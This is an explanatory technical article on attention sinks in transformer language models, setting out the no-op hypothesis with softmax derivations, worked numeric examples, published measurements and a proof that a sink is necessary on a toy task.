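# The no-op hypothesis: attention sinks as a way for softmax heads to do nothing

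## How an attention head works and what an attention sink is

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. A large model has thousands of them, and in most trained models, many heads put most of their attention on one token that carries almost no information, usually the first in the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. One explanation is the no-op hypothesis, named after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. According to the hypothesis, when a head has nothing useful to add at some point in the text, it places its attention on a token whose contribution is close to zero, because the attention calculation requires it to attend to something.

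### One head, step by step

A transformer keeps a running vector for every token, and the sequence of these vectors as they pass through the model is called the residual stream. A token's vector initially encodes little more than the token itself. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which contains many heads, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which works on each position separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the existing vector.

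Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) write out the computation for Llama in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Llama is Meta's family of openly released models, and its design strongly influenced later models such as Qwen and Mistral. The block first rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Each head then multiplies the rescaled vector by each of three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query at one position and the key at another determine how much of the second position's value the first position takes.

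For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the head computes an attention score, also called a logit:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key. (Llama also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that the score can reflect distance.) Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

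$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

An exponential is never zero or negative, so every weight is positive, and the division makes the weights of position $i$ add up to exactly one. The output of the head at position $i$ is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

A final learned matrix, the output projection, maps the outputs of all the heads in the block back to the size of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the vector at position $i$. In Llama this projection has no constant term, so a head whose output is close to zero leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

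Suppose, for example, that a head attends to three tokens and its vectors have four entries, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 2. The query of the third token is (2, 0, 2, 0), and the keys of the three tokens are (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The dot products of the query with the keys are 4, 0 and 2, and dividing them by 2 gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the value vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0), the head's output at the third token is (0.67, 0.36, 0.49, 0). Each token's contribution depends on both its weight and its value vector. The second token has the smallest weight but still contributes 0.36, because its value vector is long.

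### The causal mask and the first token

A model that learns to predict the next token must not see that token in advance. Such models therefore apply a causal mask, which adds minus infinity to the score of every position after the query's. Softmax turns these scores into weights of zero, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

The mask lets the first position attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly one, so nothing else in the text influences its vector. It is also the only position that every query can attend to.

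Many models begin every text with a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Because this token is always the same and cannot receive information from later tokens, it holds no information about the text that follows. Other models are trained on chunks cut from a long stream of documents, so any token may come first.

### How the sink came to light

A model that generates text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with the text, and an obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent entries. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023) tried this while looking for a way to run models on endless streams of text, and found that performance broke down as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of the cache.

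Xiao and colleagues measured the damage in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing among, so lower is better. When Llama-2-13B processed a book of 65,000 tokens with only the latest 1,024 in its cache, its perplexity was 5,158. When the cache held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. It hardly mattered what those first four tokens were, since perplexity was still only 5.60 when four line breaks replaced them.

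In a longer test by Xiao and colleagues, on 400,000 tokens, the size of the effect varied a good deal between models. The table gives perplexity by the number of initial tokens kept in a cache of fixed size (4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B, 2,048 for the others).

| Model | None kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
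| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

"Collapse" is the right word for Llama-2 and MPT. Falcon's perplexity rose by about half, which is bad but leaves a working model.

The three-token example shows why losing one uninformative token can do so much harm. If the first token's score were 6 instead of 2, its weight would be 0.99, and the other two tokens would share the remaining 0.01. Deleting the first token from the cache would raise their weights to 0.27 and 0.73, about 110 times their previous values, because the weights must still add up to one. The head's output, which had been almost exactly the first token's value vector, would become a mixture of two value vectors that had contributed almost nothing before. In a model where hundreds of heads behave like this, the deletion adds a large and unfamiliar update to the residual stream at every position.

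Xiao and colleagues plotted the attention of Llama-2-7B and saw that, beyond the bottom two layers, it went heavily to the initial token throughout the model. They called tokens that attract attention in this way attention sinks. *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an August 2025 retrospective from MIT HAN Lab, traces the name to graph theory, where a sink is a node in a directed graph that receives flow and passes none on. Xiao and colleagues conjectured that a query with no good match among the earlier tokens still has to assign its full attention weight somewhere, and that the model learns to put the excess on the initial tokens. Researchers who studied BERT, an earlier language model that reads text in both directions, had already noticed heads concentrating on a separator token and had suggested that this served as a kind of no-op.

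### Defining and counting sinks

There are two common ways to make "most of the attention" precise. The stricter one sets a floor under individual weights. A position $s$ is a sink for a head if

$$A_{is} \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

for every query $i$ in some set, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the first token in the example is a sink for the third token's query when its score is 6, and is not when its score is 2. This form suits proofs, and Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, states a theorem in it, with the BOS token as $s$.

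For measurements on real models an average is more practical, since a head may leave the sink at a few positions and rest on it everywhere else. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, take the mean weight that a head gives the first token over all $T$ positions of a text,

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i1}$$

and count the head as having a sink if $\alpha_1$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The share of heads above the threshold describes the whole model. They settled on $\tau = 0.3$ and texts of 64 tokens. For comparison, a head that spread its weight evenly over every position it could see would have an $\alpha_1$ of about 0.07 at that length. Gu and colleagues say openly that no principle picks out the best threshold, and they found that the measured share tends to fall as texts get longer, so figures are comparable only at the same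 length.

By this measure, 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink on the first token, compared with 97% in Mistral-7B, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in the older GPT2-XL. Further training the LLaMA models as chat assistants changed their shares little. Sinks also appear without meaningful text. On sequences of random tokens, the share for LLaMA3-8B was still 91%. It fell to zero when Gu and colleagues fed the model a single token repeated 64 times. In that case every position carries an identical vector, so nothing distinguishes the first.

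A threshold of 0.3 is lenient. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, raised it to 0.8 and ran 170 prompts through the Llama 3.1 models. In the largest, which has 405 billion parameters and 16,128 heads, 78% of heads gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. The share was 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 46% in the 8-billion-parameter one. That 46% is less than half of what Gu and colleagues reported for the closely related LLaMA3-8B. The prompts differed, but the stricter threshold probably accounts for much of the gap, so a percentage of sink heads is hard to interpret without its threshold.

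A share of heads is also different from a share of attention, though the two are easily confused. Barbero and colleagues come close to confusing them when their introduction puts "almost 80% of the attention" in the 405-billion-parameter model on the BOS token, while the figure in their table counts heads. For attention itself, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token received 46.7% of all attention averaged over the layers, and 83% in one layer.

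The unevenness between layers is typical. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tracked six models layer by layer and found that attention is spread fairly widely at the start. Then, usually within the first few layers, the BOS token's vector in the residual stream grows by a factor of a thousand or more, and the share of sink heads in later layers climbs to nearly 100%.

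In LLaMA3-8B, the first token gets high scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries of most other tokens. Gu and colleagues found that this key is much shorter than the average key, but the small angle still makes its dot product with those queries large. The first token's value vector is also much shorter than average.

Training seems to place attention sinks on the first token whether or not it is the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, but a model trained with BOS always first comes to depend on it. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters and counted the heads with a sink on the first token. In a model trained with BOS always first, 91% of heads had sinks. When BOS was removed at test time, the figure fell to 0.05% and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without BOS had sinks on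 whatever token came first in 65% of its heads, and it predicted text as well as the other model did with BOS.

Attention sinks still appear in newer designs. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model in which each query attends only to a selected part of the text. Many of its heads still give the first token a noticeable share of attention, even when nothing forces the selection to include it. Sinks also occur at delimiters such as full stops and separator tokens, on blank background patches in image transformers, and in diffusion language models, which produce text by refining many tokens at once.

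*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, argues that a large share of attention is not enough to make a token a sink. A head that looks up a name mentioned earlier may also put nearly all its weight on one token, which is unsurprising because the name is useful. A sink is strange because it receives so much attention while providing so little information. Attention is the only way a transformer moves information between positions, and training adjusts every head to improve the prediction of the next token. Yet the token that receives the most attention is often a marker that is identical in every text, or a line break that could replace that marker with almost no loss in performance.

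## The argument: why a softmax head needs somewhere to put unused attention

The idea is several years older than the term "attention sink". *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studied the 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separator token, which marks the end of each paragraph. The separator appears twice in an input of up to 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention would have given it about 1/64 of the total.

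Clark and colleagues speculated that a head attends to the separator as a kind of no-op wherever the head's function does not apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns attend mostly to the separator. Clark and colleagues doubted that the separators were collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because at the separators' own positions heads gave more than 90% of their attention to the separators themselves, and so collected little from the rest of the text. They also calculated that from layer 5 onwards, where the separator's share of attention becomes high, a small change in its attention weight would have very little effect on the model's loss. A value vector near zero would produce this result, because a little extra weight on a token adds a little of its value vector to the output.

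Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, reached the same idea while working on quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and computation. Quantization works badly when a few numbers are far larger than the rest. In two late layers of BERT, more than 97% of these outliers occurred at separators, full stops and commas. The attention head corresponding to the worst-affected dimension put almost all its weight on those tokens, which had small value vectors. Xiao and colleagues published their conjecture about surplus attention the same year. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, an opinion piece without experiments, stated the complaint most plainly: softmax suits a forced choice among alternatives, but attention uses it for annotations that should be optional.

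Put together, these arguments rest on four premises.

### Premise 1: low scores cannot mean "none of these"

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding any constant $c$ to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^c \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}} = A_{ij}$$

In the three-token example, scores of −98, −100 and −99 would give the same weights as 2, 0 and 1. A head can rank the tokens in view, but it cannot reject all of them. Miller points out that as the scores of $k$ tokens all fall towards minus infinity, their weights tend to $1/k$ rather than zero.

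How much the sum-to-one constraint matters is debatable, because it applies to the attention weights, while the rest of the model receives only the head's output. That output is an average of value vectors under positive weights, so it always lies inside the region those vectors enclose. If the region contains zero or comes close to it, the head can output almost nothing and still satisfy the constraint. If all the value vectors lie well to one side of zero, no choice of attention scores can bring the output close to zero. The output projection can't solve this, because it is one fixed matrix applied at every position and can't remove a head's output at only some of them.

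### Premise 2: at many positions the best update from a given head is none

The plainest reason is that some heads are specialized and have nothing relevant to attend to at most positions. The BERT head that links direct objects to their verbs picks the right verb 86.8% of the time, but most words are not direct objects. Barbero and colleagues describe a similar head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. It responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and attends to the BOS token otherwise. If such a head had to write an average of irrelevant tokens at all the remaining positions, it would add noise to vectors that every later layer uses.

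Still, a specialized head could have a second function. Clark and colleagues found heads, mostly in BERT's lower layers, that never put more than about 10% of their weight on any one word and so output a rough average of the whole passage. Training could in principle give every head a fallback like this. The premise depends on how often writing nothing is better than writing something, which argument alone can't settle. The closest thing to a direct test is to remove a head's output and measure how much worse the model performs.

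Barbero and colleagues give a second reason a null update is useful, which applies even when a head has relevant tokens to attend to. Attention averages vectors, and averaging through dozens of layers makes the vectors of different tokens more and more alike, a problem they call over-mixing. They prove an upper bound on how far a small change in one token's initial vector can move another token's final vector. The bound adds up the products of attention weights along every path between the two tokens through the layers. The first token receives nothing from later ones, so attention to it lies on no path between two other tokens, and shifting weight to it lowers the bound. In Gemma 7B, replacing one word ("greatest" with "best") changed the other tokens' vectors much more when the BOS token was missing, although removing BOS can also break a model in other ways. Barbero and colleagues also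 trained small models on the same amount of text with contexts of 128 to 2,048 tokens. Sinks were almost absent at 128 and became more common as the context grew.

The result at 128 tokens is some evidence against the first reason, since a specialized head should be idle about as often in a short text as in a long one. It isn't decisive, because Bondarenko and colleagues trained a BERT model on inputs of at most 128 tokens, and it still developed the large outliers that they attribute to idle heads. The over-mixing account doesn't fully support the no-op hypothesis either. It explains why weight should go to a token that carries nothing from the text, but not why that token's value vector should be zero, since a fixed, sizeable one would limit mixing just as well.

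### Premise 3: the alternatives to a null token are costly

Suppose a head has to output almost nothing at one position and a large update at another. At the first position, it could balance value vectors so that they cancel, have only small value vectors, or put its weight on one token whose value vector is close to zero.

A head can output zero if its attention weights make the value vectors cancel, as equal weights do for two opposite vectors. But value vectors carry content that changes with the text, so the head would need new weights for each new set of vectors, and often no weights work. When a position can see fewer tokens than a value vector has entries (64 in BERT), the vectors will usually be linearly independent, so no weighted average of them is exactly zero.

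Late in a long text, a head could also come close to a no-op by spreading its weight evenly over many tokens. If the value vectors of $k$ tokens have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, their average is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ as long as a typical one. That is 32% for ten tokens, 10% for a hundred and 1% for ten thousand. This works badly near the start of a text, where there are few tokens to average, and it fails wherever the value vectors share a common component, because averaging leaves that component intact.

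Making every value vector small has a bigger drawback. A token's value vector is the same whichever position attends to it, so a head with uniformly small values produces little output everywhere, including where its output would be useful. A head could instead keep large values only for the tokens whose content it delivers. The apostrophe head comes close to this. In the example that Barbero and colleagues plot, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the BOS token the smallest. If every token other than an apostrophe had a negligible value vector, the head could put its unused attention on any of them and would not need a sink. A head that moves verbs, names or content in general can't use this solution, because the tokens useful to it are all over the text.

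With a null token, the other value vectors can stay at full size. Whether the head's output at a given position is large or near zero then depends only on where that position's attention weight goes, which is computed separately for each query.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, trained a single head on a toy task that requires both behaviours. Each input contained 32 random vectors. If a vector pointed to one side of a fixed direction, the head had to output zero at that position, and otherwise it had to reproduce the vector. In their runs, training always produced a sink with a value vector close to zero, never a pattern of cancellation. However, the task favours a sink. Its vectors had 64 entries, so 32 of them are almost certainly linearly independent and cannot cancel exactly. Spreading attention evenly over them would still give an output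 about 18% as long as a typical vector. The head also had to reproduce arbitrary vectors in full, which rules out small values, and a learned offset distinguished the first position from the others. The experiment confirms that training finds the null token when the alternatives are poor, but it doesn't measure how poor they are in a language model.

### Premise 4: a fixed, always visible token is a cheap null token

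A null token is useful only if every query can attend to it. Under a causal mask, every query can attend to the first position. BERT has no such mask, and Clark and colleagues point out that its separator token is always present and is never one of the tokens hidden for the model to guess during training.

It also helps if the sink token is the same in every text. To create a null token, each head's value matrix has to map the sink token's vector to something near zero. If that vector never changes, this uses up only one of the hundreds or thousands of available directions and leaves the values of all other tokens almost unchanged. Models trained without a BOS token can get much the same benefit, because the first token's vector usually develops a few enormous entries. Su and colleagues describe these entries as confined to particular dimensions and nearly identical from one input to the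 next. They dominate the vector once the block has rescaled it, so the heads receive nearly the same input whatever the first token is.

Two training experiments support the premise. In one, Xiao and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models under identical conditions, except that one had a dedicated sink token at the start of every training sample. To process a long stream, the model trained with the sink token needed only that token in its cache, while the ordinary model needed several initial tokens because it spreads the sink's role over several positions. The two models had similar training loss curves, so the lack of a dedicated token seems to hurt prediction little.

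The second experiment tests whether a sink token has to come first in the sequence or only has to be fixed and visible to all other tokens. Diffusion language models start from text made up entirely of mask tokens and fill it in over many steps, with attention running in both directions. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, report that sinks in these models have small value vectors but change position, because they usually sit on mask tokens and the set of mask tokens changes at every step. They added one token that attends only to itself and that all other tokens can see. In a model of 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag rose from 35.2% to 48.9% with the token at the front of the sequence and to 48.2% with it at the end, so its position made little difference. The benefit was smaller in a model of 1.5 billion parameters, where HellaSwag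 accuracy rose from 59.5% to 61.3% and scores on two of the eight benchmarks fell slightly.

### How small the sink's value vector has to be

If a head really is performing a no-op through a sink, the sink's value vector has to be short, and Fesser and colleagues prove a bound on its length. Let $s$ be the sink, and suppose that a position $i$ gives it a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ while the head's output there has length at most $\delta$. Let $V_{\max}$ be the length of the longest value vector, with values and output measured in the same space. Separate the sink's contribution from everything else:

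$$o_i = A_{is} v_s + r_i, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \neq s} A_{ij} v_j$$

The other tokens share a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$, and none of their value vectors is longer than $V_{\max}$, so $\|r_i\| \leq \varepsilon V_{\max}$. Rearranging gives $A_{is} v_s = o_i - r_i$. The length of a difference is at most the sum of the two lengths, and $A_{is}$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$, so

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|v_s\| \;\leq\; \|o_i\| + \|r_i\| \;\leq\; \delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}$$

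and therefore

$$\|v_s\| \leq \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If a sink has 99% of the weight ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), the output is no longer than 0.02, and the longest value vector has length 1, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.03/0.99, or about 0.030. The other tokens have too little weight to offset a longer one enough to keep the output within 0.02.

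The bound weakens quickly as the sink's share of the attention weight falls. At 80%, with the other numbers unchanged, the limit is 0.275. At 30%, the threshold that Gu and colleagues use, the limit is 2.4, which is more than twice the length of the longest value vector and so rules out nothing. Many heads counted as having a sink in published figures could therefore produce a small output in some other way, or not produce one at all. The bound also assumes that the output is small. A strong sink alone implies nothing about the length of its value vector, so testing the hypothesis requires measuring that length separately.

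### A null sink works as a gate

The sum-to-one constraint turns out to be easy to get around once a head has a null token. If $v_s = 0$, the sink drops out of the weighted sum, and what remains factors into two parts:

$$o_i = (1 - A_{is}) \sum_{j \neq s} \tilde{A}_{ij} v_j, \qquad \tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{is}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq s} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ are the ones softmax would give if the sink did not exist. The head therefore performs ordinary attention over the other tokens and multiplies the result by a number between zero and one. Writing $Z_i$ for the sum of the other tokens' exponentials, that number is

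$$1 - A_{is} = \frac{Z_i}{Z_i + e^{s_{is}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_{is} - \ln Z_i}}$$

This is the logistic, or sigmoid, function that engineers use when they deliberately build a gate into a network. The sink's score acts as a threshold. The gate is nearly closed when the other tokens score well below that threshold, and one strong match is enough to open it.

In the three-token example, suppose the first token has a score of 6 and a value vector of zero, while the other two have scores of 0 and 1 and value vectors of (0, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0). The gate is then nearly closed at 0.009, and the output is about (0, 0.01, 0.01, 0). If the third token's score rises to 8, the gate opens to 0.88 and the output becomes about (0, 0, 1.76, 0). The gate can also be partly open, as Bondarenko and colleagues saw in BERT. The head they examined put nearly all its attention on delimiters at some positions.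 At others it split its attention between delimiters, which still got a large share, and ordinary words, which gave a partial update.

In a second version of their toy task, Fesser and colleagues required the block to leave some tokens' vectors unchanged and reduce the others to zero. The head gave a dedicated first token 99.3% of its weight when the vector had to stay unchanged and 1.2% when it had to become zero. After the output projection, the first token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with an average of 7.9 for ordinary tokens. Setting that vector to exactly zero left the model's error at 0.019. Removing the token and rescaling the remaining weights, which amounts to forcing the gate fully open, raised the error to 0.144.

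The threshold can vary from query to query, because the sink's score depends on the query as well as on the sink's key. Miller's proposed softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator, is equivalent to a null sink whose score is always zero.

### Longer contexts need higher sink scores

The gate has a weakness, which is that $Z_i$ grows with the number of tokens in view. Suppose the $n$ other tokens all have a score of 0. A sink with score $s$ then receives a weight of $e^s/(e^s + n)$. To give it a share of $1-\varepsilon$, the score has to be

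$$s = \ln n + \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

| Other tokens in view | Sink's share at a score of 6 | Score needed for a 99% share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 5.7 |
| 100 | 80.1% | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 18.4 |

A sink score high enough to absorb almost all of a head's attention in a very short text absorbs little of it at 10,000 tokens. Each tenfold increase in length requires raising the score by only about 2.3, but the model has to learn the higher score, and a head that has learned to do almost nothing at one length may affect the output at a much greater one. Barbero and colleagues expect every such mechanism to fail eventually, because there is a limit to how far apart a model's scores can be. The calculation may also help to explain why Gu and colleagues measured a smaller share of sink heads in longer texts. The harm depends on the value vectors.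 At 10,000 tokens the head would output 96% of a plain average over all the other tokens' value vectors, which is small if those vectors point in unrelated directions but not if they share a component.

Real scores are not all zero, and a few high ones raise the requirement further. Fesser and colleagues show two ways to construct a high sink score. The query and key matrices can strongly amplify the direction in which the sink's vector points, or the sink's vector can itself be very large in that direction. Bondarenko and colleagues trace the side effects of the second way. An entry has to be enormous before the rescaling to stand out after it, and the preceding feed-forward block has to produce that entry. Softmax also never outputs an exact zero, which would take an infinite gap between scores. They argue that training therefore always pushes the gap wider, so the outliers grow the longer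 it runs. The null token is easy to learn, but its outliers make the finished model harder to compress.

### Does the output have to be zero?

A head that adds the same vector wherever it has nothing to contribute tells later layers nothing, and those layers could learn to ignore it. If so, the sink's value vector could have any length. The algebra supports this objection. For any sink value, the output is

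$$o_i = v_s + (1 - A_{is}) \sum_{j \neq s} \tilde{A}_{ij}\,(v_j - v_s)$$

This is a constant plus a gated update, with every value vector shifted by $-v_s$. If another part of the model subtracts $v_s$, what remains behaves exactly like a head with a null sink. Some transformers add a learned constant after the output projection, which could do the subtraction directly. Llama lacks this term, so later blocks would have to compensate, which they could do only if the sink's value vector stays the same from text to text. Su and colleagues collect evidence that sinks in several models act as a nearly constant bias.

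There is still reason to expect something close to zero. If each of a large model's thousands of heads wrote its own constant into the same residual stream, the constants would take up part of the range that every later rescaling step has to preserve. This favors zero but doesn't prove that training ends up there. In the toy task, Fesser and colleagues changed the target so that the head had to shrink the marked vectors to a fraction of their size instead of to zero. Sinks still formed, although they were weaker, which suggests that they don't depend on the target being exactly zero. The premises therefore show why a head would benefit from a fixed place to put unused attention, with an effect that doesn't depend on the text, but they don't establish the hypothesis's further claim that this place contributes nothing in trained models.

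### What the argument predicts

Four predictions follow, and they do not all test the same part of the argument.

- Sink tokens have much smaller value vectors than other tokens, at least in heads that give them nearly all their weight. This is the prediction that separates a no-op from a constant update. The over-mixing account on its own does not make it.
- The same head rests on the sink for some inputs and becomes active for others. A head that never left the sink would be wasted capacity, and its behaviour would be no evidence of a gate.
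- Setting a dormant head's output to zero on a given input does little harm to the model's predictions. If the head were writing a constant that later layers rely on, zero would do damage, while replacing its output with its average would not.
- Sinks do not form in models whose heads can abstain, either because their attention weights need not sum to one or because they have an explicit off switch. If sinks persisted at full strength in such models, the constraint could not be their main cause. If they vanish, that supports the first premise but leaves open whether the heads needed to abstain because they had nothing to add or because they had to limit mixing.

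## A task on which the sink is provably necessary

Training produces sinks, but this doesn't show that a head needs them, because there might be another way to write nothing that training doesn't find. Ran-Milo ruled this out for one small task in a March 2026 proof, later published as a short paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL. Any single softmax head that performs the task accurately enough must put almost all its attention on the BOS token at every position where it should write nothing.

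### The task

Each token is a vector with at least five entries. The first three are labels, exactly one of which is 1. The first marks the BOS token, the second marks a trigger token, and the third marks every ordinary token. The other entries hold the token's content, which is all zeros for BOS and independent random numbers from a continuous distribution for every other token. A sequence starts with BOS and contains one trigger, which is equally likely to be at any later position.

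At the trigger's position $j$, the head must output the mean of all the tokens so far, including the trigger itself but not BOS:

$$y_j = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k$$

At every other position the target is the zero vector. Here is a sequence of four tokens with two content entries each:

| Position | Token | Vector | Target output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOS | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
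| 2 | ordinary | (0, 0, 1, 0.6, −0.2) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | trigger | (0, 1, 0, 0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
| 4 | ordinary | (0, 0, 1, −0.5, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

Ran-Milo designed the task to resemble the behavior of real heads such as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. The proof also applies, almost unchanged, to a head that must retrieve one marked token instead of an average.

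The model is a bare attention head with a causal mask. It has no feed-forward block, residual connection or positional encoding. Its loss is its single worst error over all possible sequences and positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sup_{x}\, \max_i \,\|o_i - y_i\|$$

where $o_i$ is the output at position $i$ after the output projection.

A softmax head can make this loss arbitrarily small. Its value matrix maps BOS to zero and leaves other tokens unchanged. The trigger's query gives BOS a very low score and all other tokens equal scores, which produces the mean. Every other query gives BOS a very high score, so the output is almost zero. This is the gate from the previous section, and the remaining question is whether a softmax head could solve the task another way.

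### The three theorems

The theorem for a single layer says no. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is a loss $\eta > 0$ such that every single-layer softmax model with a loss of at most $\eta$ satisfies

$$A_{i1} \geq 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i \neq j$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over random sequences. As the worst error vanishes, attention to BOS approaches one at every position except the trigger's.

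The theorem for several layers is weaker. It concerns a stack of $D$ such layers with one head each, and sequences whose trigger is at position 3 or later. If the loss is small enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ there is at least one layer $d$, and at least one position $i$ that holds neither BOS nor the trigger, for which

$$A^{(d)}_{i1} \geq 1-\varepsilon$$

The remaining theorem replaces softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weight that position $i$ gives position $k$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_{ik})/(i-1)$, with a divisor of 1 at the first position, and the weights need not add up to one. Ran-Milo constructs a head that solves the task exactly with zero attention on BOS. The score from $i$ to $k$ is 1 if $i$ is the trigger and $k$ is any token other than BOS, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the trigger gives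 the three tokens it can attend to weights of 0, ½ and ½, which yields the mean of the non-BOS tokens. At the other positions every weight is zero, and so is the output. Without the divisor, ReLU attention could not take an average, because repeating the earlier tokens would double its output.

### Why a softmax head has no alternative

The proof assumes that the head leaves some weight on ordinary tokens at positions where it should output nothing, and derives a contradiction. Let $V$ be the value matrix combined with the output projection, so that $Vz$ is what a token $z$ would contribute if it received an attention weight of 1. Let $\eta$ be the largest error.

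BOS can attend only to itself, and its target is zero. Its own contribution, $V x_1$, can therefore be no longer than $\eta$.

Now take the short sequence (BOS, $z$), where $z$ is an ordinary token that gives itself a weight of $w$. The output at its position is

$$o_2 = (1-w)\,V x_1 + w\,Vz$$

This output must also be no longer than $\eta$, and the BOS term accounts for at most another $\eta$, so

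$$\|Vz\| \leq \frac{2\eta}{w}$$

If the error is 0.001 and the token puts 10% of its attention on itself, the length of $Vz$ is at most 0.02, so the head has almost erased the token's content.

The same holds in longer sequences. Each additional token adds a positive term to softmax's denominator, which lowers the weights of the tokens already there. If $z$ receives weight from some later ordinary token in a long sequence, it receives at least as much when the sequence contains only BOS and those two tokens. Ran-Milo uses this to show that $\|Vz\|$ is at most $4\eta/w$ in that case. The comparison works because the model has no positional encoding, so two tokens produce the same score wherever they appear.

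Next, put a trigger $t$ after $z$. The target at the trigger is $(z+t)/2$, and the output is

$$o_3 = A_{31} V x_1 + A_{32} V z + A_{33} V t$$

Suppose we replace $z$ with another ordinary token $z'$ that differs from it by 1 in a single content entry. The target then changes by ½. If the head has nearly erased both $z$ and $z'$, the first two terms of the output are negligible. The third can still change, because the trigger's weight on itself may depend on $z$, but only along the fixed direction of $Vt$. The theorem needs at least two content entries because a single direction can't align closely with both. For at least one choice of entry, the target therefore changes by 0.35 or more at right angles to $Vt$. With the numbers above, the output can change by at most 0.042 at right angles to $Vt$. The errors allowed at the trigger can account for only another 0.002, so the head's error on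 at least one of the two sequences must exceed the limit.

In general, the head may leave weight on ordinary tokens in only some sequences. Ran-Milo shows that if this happens with any fixed positive probability, the erased tokens include pairs that differ in one content entry by at least a fixed amount. The argument then works for small enough $\eta$. It requires content drawn from a continuous distribution with bounded density, since otherwise nearly all the probability could be concentrated on almost identical tokens.

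The proof needs one more step for positions after the trigger, because they can also attend to the trigger. When the trigger is at position 2, the target is the trigger's own vector, so the head can't map that vector to zero. Later positions must output zero, so they can give the trigger only negligible weight. Any weight not on BOS must then be on ordinary tokens. Moving the trigger to the end of the sequence prevents those positions from attending to it, which can only raise their weights on ordinary tokens. The argument for positions before the trigger then applies.

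### What trained models do

Ran-Milo also trained models on sequences of 16 tokens, with 16 entries per vector and content drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Training minimized the squared error and stopped once the largest error in a batch of 128 sequences was below 0.01.

On 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8, the one-layer softmax model put almost all its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position, with hardly any variation between sequences. A ReLU model with otherwise identical settings reached similar accuracy while putting almost no attention on BOS.

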